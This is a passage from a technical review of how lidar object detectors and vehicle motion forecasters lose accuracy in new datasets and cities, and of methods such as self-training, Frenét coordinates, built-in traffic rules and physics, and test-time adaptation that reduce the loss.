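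Mixing source and target data at first made the car detector worse. The network rescales its internal features by their mean and variance in each batch of training scenes, and these statistics differ between two lidars. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping separate statistics for source and target while sharing all the weights.

| Training in the later rounds | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
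|---|---|---|---|
| Target pseudo-labels only | 73.4 | 56.3 | 53.5 |
| With source scenes, shared statistics | 68.1 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| With source scenes, separate statistics | 74.6 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

These scores are for Waymo to KITTI and again use KITTI's average object sizes. The next table gives the results without that information. Each cell lists the 3D AP for the unadapted detector, ST3D and ST3D++, with the score of a reference detector trained on the target dataset in brackets. The IoU threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for the other two classes.

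| Move | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 → 61.8 → 65.6 (73.5) | 43.1 → 48.3 → 53.9 (41.3) | 43.8 → 46.1 → 53.4 (60.3) |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 → 54.1 → 62.4 (73.5) | 34.6 → 42.6 → 44.0 (41.3) | 11.1 → 21.2 → 23.9 (60.3) |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 → 59.2 → 59.9 (68.8) | 33.4 → 32.5 → 35.5 (39.2) | 28.9 → 30.3 → 34.5 (39.2) |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 → 20.2 → 20.9 (34.9) | 5.0 → 5.1 → 8.9 (18.9) | 2.7 → 3.4 → 4.8 (11.7) |

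ST3D++ improved on ST3D in every comparison. For cars, it closed 83 per cent of the performance gap when adapting from Waymo to KITTI and 80 per cent from nuScenes to KITTI, but still only 39 per cent on Lyft's data and 21 per cent on nuScenes.

The Waymo-trained detector already beat the reference for pedestrians on KITTI before adaptation, so beating it after adaptation is less impressive, and the share of the gap closed has no meaning there. The likely reason is a shortage of local examples, since KITTI's training set has 3,712 frames and Waymo's has 158,081.

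Yang and colleagues also merged five consecutive nuScenes sweeps to make the data denser. This raised the ST3D++ score for cars on KITTI from 62.4 to 68.2 but lowered the score for pedestrians from 44.0 to 27.9. They suggest that merging blurs pedestrians because their posture changes between sweeps, whereas a car keeps its shape.

### Adapting without source data, and with repeated drives

A company that buys a detector may not receive its training data. *Attentive Prototypes for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection* (2021) gives privacy and limited memory as reasons for adapting a detector without that data. ST3D already does so after its first step, because its later rounds use only target recordings, but ST3D++ still needs the training data after that step.

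An earlier source-free method, SF-UDA3D, generates pseudo-labels at several scales and uses a tracker to identify the best ones. It raised a PointRCNN detector's score from 21.9 to 54.5 between nuScenes and KITTI, closing 56 per cent of the gap. In *Uncertainty-aware Mean Teacher for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptive 3D Object Detection*, Hegde, Sindagi and colleagues (2021) point out that a confidence threshold cannot remove a pseudo-label that is wrong but has high confidence. Their method trains a student network on pseudo-labels from a teacher network and gives the student's loss less weight where the model is uncertain.

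In a recorded drive, a car that is too far away to detect in one lidar sweep may be close a few seconds later, and its path links the two moments. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (2021) uses vehicle dynamics and offline analysis of the recording to produce pseudo-labels for such distant objects. This raised the KITTI score of a detector trained on nuScenes from 45.5 to 70.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

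Other work uses several drives along one route. This can help separate road users, such as pedestrians, from scenery, such as poles, because only the scenery is there every time. *Pseudo Label Refinery for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Cross-dataset 3D Object Detection* (2024) cites a method of this kind by You, Luo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues relied on the same principle in 2017 when they compared pairs of Street View images.

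Scores from these studies are difficult to compare because their unadapted baselines differ. For PointRCNN trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, the unadapted score at the 0.7 threshold is 21.9 in the SF-UDA3D study, 39.6 in the study of another method, MLC-Net, and 42.8 in the ST3D++ study. That 21-point range is wider than the 13-point range of the adapted scores, which are 54.5, 55.4 and 67.5.

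### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses camera images to help adapt a detector that needs only lidar once trained. Its method, MMAssist, assumes that a photograph of a car changes less between datasets than the car's lidar points do. A pretrained vision model turns each object's image into features, and a vision-language model writes a short description of the object. The lidar detector learns to produce features that match both, first on the source data and later on the target data. A camera-based detector also supplies pseudo-labels for objects more than 30 metres away, where lidar detectors miss the most.

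Their comparison covers three moves and cars only. With the same version of SECOND as before, the best scores were:

| Move | ST3D | Best method | Share of the gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 61.8 | GroupEXP-DA, 73.7 | 100% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 54.1 | MMAssist, 69.8 | 93% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 20.2 | MMAssist and CMDA, 24.6 | 42% |

On KITTI, this detector now has little left to gain against its reference. With PV-RCNN, whose reference is 82.5, the best results closed 87 and 90 per cent of the gap. On nuScenes, a large part of the progress came from DTS, a 2023 method that addresses the difference in density directly by randomly varying the number of lidar beams during training. It closed 33 per cent of the gap, about twice ST3D's share. MMAssist builds on DTS, and its additions raised the score from 52.7 to 56.8 in a test with PointPillars between Waymo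 and KITTI.

*MUSDA* (Lu, Khatounabadi and Radha, 2026) adapts a detector from two source datasets at once. It trains the detector on lidar and camera data from nuScenes and Lyft, and adapts it to Waymo's data. It uses discriminators to align features across the datasets, as Chen and colleagues did for segmentation, and learns a short code for each source dataset. When the detector runs, it predicts once with each code and merges the overlapping boxes. Each box is weighted by its confidence divided by 1 + d, where d measures how much the features of that class differ between the source and the target.

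| Class | Unadapted | Plain pseudo-labels | MUSDA | Reference | Share closed by MUSDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 63.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 29% |
| Pedestrian | 53.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 83.7 | 34% |
| Cyclist | 20.0 | 20.7 | 28.0 | 61.5 | 19% |

These scores use IoU thresholds of 0.5 for cars and 0.3 for the other classes, so they are not comparable with ST3D's.

Preparing the data raised scores far more than adaptation did. When Lu and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes alone and tested it on Waymo's data, it scored 25.8 for cars and 17.3 for pedestrians. They then set the ground to the same height in both datasets, stopped using the brightness of the lidar returns, stopped predicting velocity and merged the object classes into one common list. The scores rose to 61.0 and 55.5. None of these changes addresses differences between cities. An unadapted model can therefore score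 poorly because the datasets are formatted differently, and a study that fixes this only for its adapted model would greatly exaggerate the value of its method.

### How much of this applies to a new city

None of these experiments tests a detector in a new city with the same sensor. Waymo to Lyft is the closest to a plain change of city, since both datasets are American and both main lidars have 64 beams. But Lyft's scenes have fewer than half as many points, and its labelling rules differ. ST3D closed 34 per cent of the Waymo-to-Lyft gap with one detector and 15 per cent with the other. These figures are a better guide to a move between American cities than the 75 per cent on KITTI. A company that kept its own lidar and labelling rules would lose less accuracy to begin with, but these experiments don't show how much of that loss self-training would recover.

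The choice of settings is another weakness. ST3D's threshold for accepting a pseudo-label is 0.6. Raising it to 0.7 lowered the score on KITTI from 73.4 to 66.2, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 70.2. Yang and colleagues measured this with KITTI's labels, which a company entering a new city would not have. In ST3D++, φ varies between 0 and 0.5 depending on the move, and the move to nuScenes uses an extra augmentation. The range for random scaling is also skewed towards smaller cars, which suits a move to Germany. The best evidence against this criticism is that ST3D improved the score in all five additional moves without retuning, so it can help without exact tuning, though four of the gains were modest.

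Rare classes gain least from adaptation in some cases but not all. From nuScenes to KITTI, ST3D++ closed 26 per cent of the gap for cyclists, against 80 per cent for cars, and MUSDA also did worst on cyclists. From Waymo to nuScenes, however, ST3D++ closed slightly more of the gap for cyclists than for cars. More generally, cyclists' scores stay low after adaptation, at 23.9 on KITTI after training on nuScenes and 4.8 on nuScenes after training on Waymo.

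More labelled source data may help such classes more than better pseudo-labels would. Adding Lyft to nuScenes raised the unadapted detector's cyclist score on Waymo's data from 7.3 to 20.0, a larger gain than the 8 points that MUSDA then added. Lyft has more labelled cyclists per frame than nuScenes. A detector that rarely finds cyclists produces few pseudo-labels for them, while existing labels from another city don't depend on what the detector finds.

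## Motion forecasts in unseen cities, from 2021

Motion forecasts get worse in new cities because the roads and the driving differ. A forecasting model's inputs are positions from detectors and a lane map, which have much the same form in every city. It does not receive the images or lidar points behind many of the drops in performance described so far.

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) converted several forecasting datasets to one format and ran the same models on all of them. To forecast a vehicle's path, a model receives the last two seconds of movement for that vehicle and its neighbours, at ten positions per second. It also receives the map within 100 metres (lane centres, road lines, crossings, speed bumps and stop signs) as points half a metre apart, with the direction of each lane. All coordinates are relative to the vehicle, so the input contains no explicit information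 about which city it is in. The model returns six possible paths for the next six seconds and a probability for each.

Such data can teach a model rules that hold anywhere, for example that cars follow their lane and slow down for bends. It can also teach local regularities, such as how sharply streets curve, how fast cars leave a junction or how often they turn left. Both fit the training city equally well, so training does not favour the general rules. Often the model barely needs the map, because extending the past track usually gives a good forecast for straight trajectories. Feng and colleagues found that between 54 and 68 per cent of the trajectories in three large datasets are straight.

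### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the shape of roads to test whether forecasting models follow them. They used three models trained on Argoverse 1, which was recorded in Miami and Pittsburgh. On the original roads, the models almost never predicted a path that left the drivable area.

The method moves each point of the map sideways, starting 5 metres ahead of the vehicle, and moves the vehicles' tracks in the same way. In one of the team's examples, the shift is 0.002x³ metres, where x is the distance into the bend. After 10 metres, the lane has moved 2 metres sideways and points 31 degrees away from its old direction. It keeps that new direction from then on. Other versions add a second bend in the opposite direction or turn the road into a wave.

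A car has to be able to drive the new road, so the team limited its speed to

v = √(μgR)

where R is the radius of the tightest bend, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. In the example, R is about 13 metres and the limit is 34 km/h. If the recorded car was going faster, the method slows down its past track.

For each scene and model, the team tried up to 60 variations and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one predicted point off the road.

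| Model | Original road | Single bend | Double bend | Wave | Worst of all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Rule-based model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule-based model follows the centre of the lane within a car's steering limits. Its score of zero confirms that the altered roads are drivable. The learned models failed although the map showed the bend. DATF and WIMP do not give probabilities, so the team scored only the path closest to the true one, and both models still failed.

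Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models rely on a car's past track. In most of the training data, the track is enough to tell where the car is going, but on the altered roads it contains almost no sign of the bend. The predicted paths also left the road more often in left bends than in right ones, which may reflect an imbalance in the training data.

The figures in the last column are worst cases. The team could find a bend that made LaneGCN fail for 66 per cent of the scenes, which does not mean that it fails on 66 per cent of bends. With the gentlest changes, its forecasts left the road in 8 per cent of scenes. For a 10-metre bend like the one in the example, the changes range from about 6 to 42 degrees.

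The past tracks are also less informative than real ones. Drivers usually brake before a sharp bend, and a forecasting model could use that braking as a cue, but the altered scenes only cap the car's speed at the point where its tyres would start to slide.

The team searched 20,000 map squares from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico) for real roads that resembled the altered ones. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some of these locations and stayed on it at others. These selected examples show that real roads can cause the failure, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Paris or any other city. The maps came from OpenStreetMap, which supplies roads without recorded traffic, so the team had no real drives to compare the forecasts with.

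Training LaneGCN for another ten epochs on a mix of original and altered scenes reduced its worst-case rate from 66 to 46 per cent without changing its errors on the original roads. However, the test used the same kinds of bend as the extra training, and a new city will also have junctions and merging lanes that these three formulas cannot produce.

### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) measured the loss in performance on recorded traffic. Their forecasting data comes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company, and contains 600,000 scenes from six places. Each scene has five seconds of past movement and five seconds to predict.

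The team trained its models on 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow. It then tested them on other dry Moscow scenes and on two groups of new places, one for developing methods and one for the final evaluation. The table gives the minFDE in metres for two model designs, each allowed up to five paths. The first design imitates recorded drivers one step at a time. The second, a deep imitative model, learns how probable each whole path is.

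| Test set | Step-by-step imitation | Deep imitative model |
|---|---|---|
| Development: Moscow | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| Development: Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin | 2.11 | 1.72 |
| Evaluation: Moscow | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Evaluation: Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | 2.42 | 1.98 |

Errors were 15 to 23 per cent higher in the first group of new places and 31 to 40 per cent higher in the second. Traffic keeps right in Russia, Israel and the United States, so differences in driving side did not contribute to the higher errors.

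Weather may have contributed to the higher error in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, where some scenes have rain or snow, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. The paper's counts show that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 scenes there, or 21 per cent, were wet or snowy. If the dry scenes were as easy as those in Moscow, the first model would need an average error of about 5 metres on the wet or snowy ones to reach 2.42 overall. This estimate counts every scene equally, whereas the score is an average over vehicles.

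It is harder to rule out that traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor is simply more difficult to predict than Moscow's. The team did not report results for a model trained on those cities, so the increase in error could come from differences in traffic as well as from the cities being new to the model. The sampling also favoured scenes in which Yandex's forecaster had made mistakes, so errors on ordinary drives may be lower.

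Averaging five models instead of using one reduced the first design's error in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor from 2.42 to 2.28 metres. It made almost no difference to the second design's error there (1.98 and 2.00 metres).

Malinin and colleagues also wanted the models to recognise unfamiliar situations, so that a car could drive more cautiously or request help from a remote operator. Each model gives an uncertainty score for every vehicle. In a random pair of cases, one from Moscow and one from the new cities, a useful score should nearly always be higher for the new city. It was higher only 51 to 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The team suggests that traffic is so hard to predict everywhere that the scores are high in Moscow too. The forecasts got worse in the new cities, and the scores gave no usable warning of this. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the same recordings to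 test a detector of unfamiliar scenes based on the network's gradients, which measure how its output depends on its weights.

### Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore

Feng and colleagues compared models trained in other cities with one trained in the test city, which the Moscow study did not do. They trained AutoBot, a small forecasting network, separately on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, and tested each version in all three. The scores are brier-minFDE, so lower is better. Bold figures are for the model trained in the test city, and the figures in brackets show how much worse the other models did there.

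| Tested in | Trained in Pittsburgh | Trained in Boston | Trained in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | **2.4** | 4.1 (+1.7) | 4.9 (+2.5) |
| Boston | 2.7 (+0.5) | **2.2** | 3.5 (+1.3) |
| Singapore | 3.5 (+1.4) | 3.4 (+1.3) | **2.1** |

In every city, the model trained there performed best. The three local models had similar scores, so Pittsburgh is only slightly harder than the other two cities for a model trained there, but it was by far the hardest for models trained elsewhere.

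Feng and colleagues note that the model trained in Singapore did worst on average, and say this is expected because Singapore drives on the left. The side of the road cannot be the whole explanation, because the Boston model's performance worsened by 1.7 in Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, and by only 1.3 in Singapore.

In Pittsburgh, the Singapore model scored 0.8 worse than the Boston model, which was also new to the city. In Boston, it scored 0.8 worse than the Pittsburgh model. So roughly 0.8 of the Singapore model's drop in performance in each city is specific to having trained in Singapore. The rest (1.7 in Pittsburgh and 0.5 in Boston) also affects a model trained in another city where traffic keeps right. The 0.8 includes the effects of everything unusual about Singapore, such as its road layout, and not just driving on the left.

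The planner that Karnchanachari and colleagues trained only in Las Vegas also lost more accuracy in some cities where people drive on the right than in others. Its open-loop score was 0.57 in Boston but much lower in Pittsburgh, where it lost about four-fifths as much as it did in Singapore.

Traffic side could still matter, because it changes the shape of turns. Left turns are wide in Boston and tight in Singapore, and right turns are the reverse, so a model that has learned the usual width of each turn in one city will be wrong about both in the other. But the map contains the direction of every lane, so a model that has learned to follow the lanes should lose little accuracy when traffic changes sides.

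Training on mirrored scenes could show how much of the loss comes from driving on the other side of the road. Flipping every map and track from Singapore left to right would produce right-hand traffic with the same speeds and spacing on mirrored roads. If a model trained on the flipped scenes scored about 2.7 in Boston instead of 3.5, the side of the road would account for the 0.8 difference. If it still scored 3.5, the loss would have another cause. None of the studies discussed here ran this test, although it needs no new recordings.

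### Training data, speed and road layout

Each city in Feng and colleagues' table supplied 10,000 samples, so the amount of training data cannot explain why some moves between cities reduce accuracy more than others. The nuScenes comparison by Manas and colleagues lacks this control, because Boston had more scenes than Singapore. But 10,000 is a small number compared with the 1.8 million trajectories in Waymo's forecasting dataset. A model trained on so few samples may depend more on local patterns, and accuracy might fall less with a full-size training set.

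The home scores may also be inflated. nuPlan has no official split for forecasting, and its cars often repeated the same routes. If a model's home test included streets it had trained on, some of its drop in performance in another city would also have occurred on unfamiliar streets in its home city.

Variety in the training data could explain why performance worsened by 0.5 when models moved from Pittsburgh to Boston and by 1.7 in the other direction. A model trained on many kinds of junction and bend should perform better elsewhere. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) reports a similar asymmetry between Argoverse and INTERACTION, a dataset of interactive traffic scenes. Training on INTERACTION and testing on Argoverse raised the final error by 0.28 metres, more than the reverse did, and the paper attributes this to the narrower range of situations in INTERACTION.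 Pittsburgh's streets may well be more varied than Boston's in the same sense, but Feng and colleagues compared the variety of whole datasets, not of these two cities.

Small differences in speed could produce losses this large. If a model's forecast speeds are 1 km/h too high, its forecast positions will be 1.7 metres too far ahead after six seconds, which is as much as the Boston model lost in Pittsburgh. Part of a loss can also come from the probabilities, because brier-minFDE adds a penalty of up to 1 for low confidence in the best path. The Pittsburgh model's loss of 0.5 in Boston could come entirely from this penalty, with paths as accurate as the local model's. Splitting the distance error into parts along and across the lane would help identify the cause, since a wrong speed mostly shifts a forecast along the lane and a wrongly predicted bend shifts it sideways.

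The most direct recent evidence on road layout comes from *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a planner on three unfamiliar sites in Aichi, Japan, after tuning it to the nearby campus of Nagoya University. Traffic keeps left at the campus and at all three sites. Over eight seconds, the planned path strayed sideways from the line of its starting lane by an average of 4.5 metres on a research campus, 4.8 in a suburb and 31.9 in an open park. The park has an unusual layout, whereas all the training sites have paired lanes in opposite directions.

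Li and colleagues then continued training the part shared by all versions of the planner, using only scenes from the original sites. They rotated lanes by up to 45 degrees, warped lane centres by up to 3 metres and removed some lane boundaries. This more than halved that part's sideways distance in the park, a new place for the planner, and rotation helped most. Only the geometry of the training scenes had changed, so this result supports layout as a cause.

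The measure has a serious weakness, though, because a plan that correctly follows a curved road also moves away from the line of its starting lane. A smaller distance is therefore not always better. The test had only 24 scenes across the three sites, and the distances in the park varied by as much as their average. The test also concerns the path of the planner's own car, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of other vehicles.

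Cities also differ in their mix of road users, which a lane map does not show. *HetroD* (2026) tested two larger forecasters, MTR and Wayformer, on drone recordings of dense traffic in which many kinds of vehicles share the road with pedestrians and cyclists. Models trained on Waymo's data or nuScenes generally over-predicted movement there. In the crowded scenes the researchers inspected, MTR trained on Waymo's data also missed subtle interactions between road users. Some of the drop in performance may come from the recording method, because a drone captures nearly complete tracks while a car's sensors lose sight of vehicles hidden behind others.

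## Making forecasts hold up in new places, from 2022

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by changing the coordinates a forecasting model works in, building in knowledge that holds in every city, and updating the model while it is in use. None of these methods requires human labels from the new city, but they differ in what else they need and how soon they can help.

### Describing a path relative to its lane

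Cars on a bend have different x and y coordinates over time from cars on a straight road, even if their drivers behave the same way. Frenét coordinates remove this difference by describing each position with s, the distance along the lane's centreline, and d, the sideways offset from it.

Maps store a centreline as points joined by straight segments. Suppose one runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and then bends left towards (16, 8), with all distances in metres. A car keeps 1 metre to the left of it and passes through (2, 1), (8, 1), (11.6, 3.8) and (15.2, 8.6). The third position converts as follows:

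1. Find the nearest point on the centreline. The second segment lies on the line y = 4x/3 − 40/3, and the perpendicular from (11.6, 3.8) meets it at (12.4, 3.2).
2. Measure the offset between those two points: d = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.
3. Add the length of the first segment to the distance along the second: s = 10 + √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 14.
4. Subtract the car's starting value of s, which is 2, to get 12.

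The four positions become (0, 1), (6, 1), (12, 1) and (18, 1). A car that covered 6 metres per step on a straight road would have the same coordinates, so this path would look like the training data of a model trained only on straight roads.

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, added this conversion to five existing forecasters and called it Frenét+. Their method first chooses a centreline by scoring each candidate on how close it is to the car's past track and how similar its shape is, then taking the best. It can pick the wrong centreline before a junction, where the lanes for turning and going straight may share the same approach.

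To test the idea, they built a benchmark called argoverse-shift from 245,414 Argoverse 1 sequences. They described each sequence by 21 features, such as lane angle, reduced these to two numbers and clustered the sequences into ten groups. They used 143,202 sequences from seven groups for training and another 35,800 from the same groups for testing on familiar kinds of road. They used the 66,412 sequences in the other three groups for testing on unfamiliar kinds. The table gives the minFDE in metres with six predicted paths.

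| Forecaster | Familiar roads | Unfamiliar roads | Familiar, with Frenét+ | Unfamiliar, with Frenét+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 4.42 | 4.73 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The three strongest models' error was 5 to 15 per cent higher on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones without Frenét+, and less than 2 per cent higher with it. Since the models with Frenét+ did almost equally well on both sets, the unfamiliar roads are probably not much harder. Frenét+ also slightly raised the error on familiar roads, so the practical gain is smaller than those percentages suggest. On unfamiliar roads, it reduced the error by 3 per cent for LaneGCN, 8 per cent for WIMP and 9 per cent for HiVT. Ye and colleagues think LaneGCN's error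 rose only slightly even without Frenét+ because the model already uses the relative positions of centrelines.

Each group can contain roads from both Miami and Pittsburgh, so the benchmark tests a change in road shape but not in local speeds and driving habits. Ye and colleagues point out that the groups do not overlap, but the algorithm that forms them always produces separate groups, even when the data has no natural divisions.

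Polynomials are another way to describe a path. If a car travelling at 12 metres per second brakes gently, its distance after t seconds might be 12t − 0.5t². The formula's coefficients replace the 60 positions that sensors would record over six seconds at ten per second, and they would be the same at two per second. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) use polynomials for both the paths and the road geometry, in the model's input and output. To test how well models transfer, they converted two large datasets to the same format and prediction task.

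Yao and colleagues' model performed nearly as well as the best existing models on familiar data and was significantly more robust on unfamiliar data. It is also much smaller, so its use of polynomials may not be the only reason it is more robust. The researchers argue that competitions should also test models on unfamiliar data, since current rankings measure only performance on familiar data. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) extends and refines the method.

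### Building in traffic rules

Manas and colleagues designed a forecaster that learns traffic rules before it learns from recorded drives. It assigns a probability to each of 415 fixed candidate paths. The rules are to stay within the road boundaries, stop at red lights, yield at stop and yield signs, and let pedestrians cross. A language model turns each rule from plain English into a short program, which a person checks. The programs mark which candidate paths obey the rules in each training scene.

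In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict which paths are legal. In the second, it learns which path the driver took, with a penalty for moving away from what it learned in the first:

loss = −log p(y | h) + (λ/2)(θ − θ̃)ᵀ Σ̃⁻¹ (θ − θ̃)

Here p(y | h) is the probability the model gives to the true path, given the features h of the scene. θ are the weights of the last layer, θ̃ are their values after the first stage, and Σ̃ is the remaining uncertainty about them. The paper has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward large changes and must be a slip. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 if its variance after the first stage is 0.01, but only 0.005 if the variance is 1. Training on recorded drives can therefore easily change the weights that the rules left uncertain.

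The table compares the full method with a simpler forecaster, with and without rules. The scores are single-path minADE in metres, averaged over five runs.

| Trained in | Tested in | Simpler model, no rules | Simpler model, with rules | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 4.50 | 4.39 | 4.27 |
| Singapore | Boston | 5.36 | 5.17 | 4.97 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.43 | 4.35 | 4.28 |
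| Boston | Singapore | 4.82 | 4.65 | 4.48 |

The full method reduced the error in the unfamiliar city by about 7 per cent in both directions between Boston and Singapore. Roughly half of that gain also appeared in the home city, so that half comes from a better model in general. The extra error caused by changing cities fell from 0.39 to 0.20 metres in Singapore and from 0.86 to 0.70 metres in Boston.

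Rules account for only part of this. Adding them to the simpler model reduced the loss from the move by 0.08 metres in Boston and 0.09 in Singapore, while that model's individual scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 metres between runs. The full method also has a final layer that separates uncertainty due to missing training data from uncertainty due to unpredictable drivers. In a test on both cities together, this layer alone reduced the error from 4.53 to 4.22 metres, and adding the rules reduced it only slightly further, to 4.15. Adding just the stopping rules gave 4.10, while adding just the road-boundary rule gave 4.25, no improvement on the layer alone.

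Rules helped more when training data was scarce, improving the simpler model by 0.22 metres with the full training set and by 0.31 metres with a tenth of it. But Manas and colleagues warn that a rule may not describe what drivers actually do. None of their rules covers which side of the road to drive on, the most obvious legal difference between the two cities.

### Building in the physics of a car

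Cars obey the same laws of motion everywhere. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, start each forecast from the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = (v tan δ)/L, v̇ = a

A dot means the rate of change. The position is (x, y), θ is the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle, L the distance between the axles and a the acceleration. A car with L = 2.8 metres, travelling at 10 metres per second with its wheels turned by 5 degrees, changes heading by about 18 degrees per second. Under these equations, a car cannot slide sideways, regardless of the training data.

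A neural network predicts only the turning rate θ̇ and the acceleration v̇, and a numerical solver calculates the path from them. The model repeats this with six different networks to get six possible paths. The equations only partly constrain the forecast, because the network predicts the turning rate directly, with no limit on the steering angle, and further layers then adjust the paths to the map and the traffic.

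A second component tries to keep only those map features that matter in every city. It replaces half of the features with random numbers and makes a second forecast, Ỹ, to compare with the ordinary forecast Y. Training minimises

loss = error(Y) + error(Ỹ) + λ × (mean squared distance between Y and Ỹ)

with λ = 1. The model thus learns to manage without the replaced half. Zong and colleagues call the other half "domain-invariant", but in their main experiment all the training data came from Pittsburgh. Data from one city cannot reveal which features differ between cities, so the component may work simply by making the model less dependent on any particular detail.

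In the first experiment, models were trained on 35,058 nuPlan scenes from Pittsburgh and tested without adjustment on nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore. In the second, they were trained on a tenth of Waymo's forecasting data, from six cities, and tested on nuPlan. The scores are minFDE in metres with up to six predicted paths, averaged over three seeds.

| Forecaster | nuPlan (Pittsburgh) to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
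|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided model | 2.21 | 1.95 |
| Wayformer | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| Forecast-MAE | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| AutoBot | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| MTR | 3.24 | 2.13 |
| SMART | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| APE | 9.21 | 8.37 |

The physics-guided model beat Wayformer, the best of the other models, by 16 per cent after training in one city, but by only 4 per cent after training in six. Zong and colleagues accept that ordinary models can learn general patterns with enough data. Like the traffic rules, the built-in physics seems most useful when training data is limited.

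The larger margin is also less reliable than it looks. The model kept 50 per cent of map features, and the team compared this setting with others on nuScenes, the test dataset. The error was 2.01 metres at 50 per cent but 2.57 at 40 and 2.44 at 60, close to Wayformer's score. A result that depends so heavily on one setting may be partly luck, and a company entering a new city would have no labelled data to find the best setting. The 2.01 also differs from the 2.21 in the main comparison, although both supposedly describe the same model and test.

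Removing the physics raised the error from 2.01 to 2.53 metres, removing the feature replacement raised it to 2.65, and removing both raised it to 3.91. The network without either component is therefore less accurate than most of its rivals, and adding either one makes it about as accurate as they are.

### An earlier method that failed the new test

Adaptive Prediction Ensemble (APE) came last in both experiments, although its designers built it to generalize. It chooses between a learned forecast and a simple rule that the car keeps its current velocity. Zong and colleagues explain that the rule fails on curves, so APE has no good forecast to choose when the learned one is also wrong at an unfamiliar turn.

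Another reason is probably that APE returned a single path, while the other methods had six attempts. APE's brier-minFDE exactly equals its minFDE in both experiments, which is possible only if it always gave its best path a probability of 1. A final error of 9 metres is not unusual for one path. In Manas and colleagues' tests on nuScenes, their full method's single-path error was between 9 and 12 metres, even when they trained and tested it in the same city. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether APE's idea works.

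### Learning from what drivers did next

Forecasting suits test-time adaptation unusually well because the vehicle can automatically check its predictions, which it can't do for object detection. Six seconds after a forecast, the vehicle's tracker has recorded where the other car went. That record is only as accurate as the tracker, which can lose a car behind a truck.

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, update only the last layer of the network. It multiplies the features Φ of a situation by weights w to predict the next movement y. The model also tracks its uncertainty about the weights, S. After each observation, a Kalman filter corrects them:

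K = SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ + Σ)⁻¹, w ← w + K(y − Φw), S ← S − KΦS

Σ is the variance that learning cannot remove, such as that from a driver's free choice at a junction. In a simplified example with one weight, a car would cover 5 metres in the next half-second at its current speed, so Φ = 5. The model starts with w = 1, S = 0.04 and Σ = 1, and forecasts 5 metres, but the car covers only 4. The gain K is 0.2/2, or 0.1, so w falls to 0.9, and the next forecast at the same speed is 4.5 metres. S falls to 0.02, which makes the next correction smaller. At a junction where Σ is 9, the same 1-metre error would have reduced w only to 0.98.

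The method is called meta-learning because training includes these corrections. The rest of the network learns features that allow a few corrections to improve the forecast. The filter uses only the next position, so it can start after one time step. It adapts to each road user separately.

Ivanovic and colleagues trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto. When they supplied Lyft data before the test, it took 200 samples for their method to become more accurate than fine-tuning the whole network. When the model adapted during driving, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate but too slow for real time. Much of the early improvement came from adjusting to Lyft's shorter time interval rather than to Palo Alto. Lyft's data has ten positions per second and nuScenes has two, so the forecasts overshot before the model adapted.

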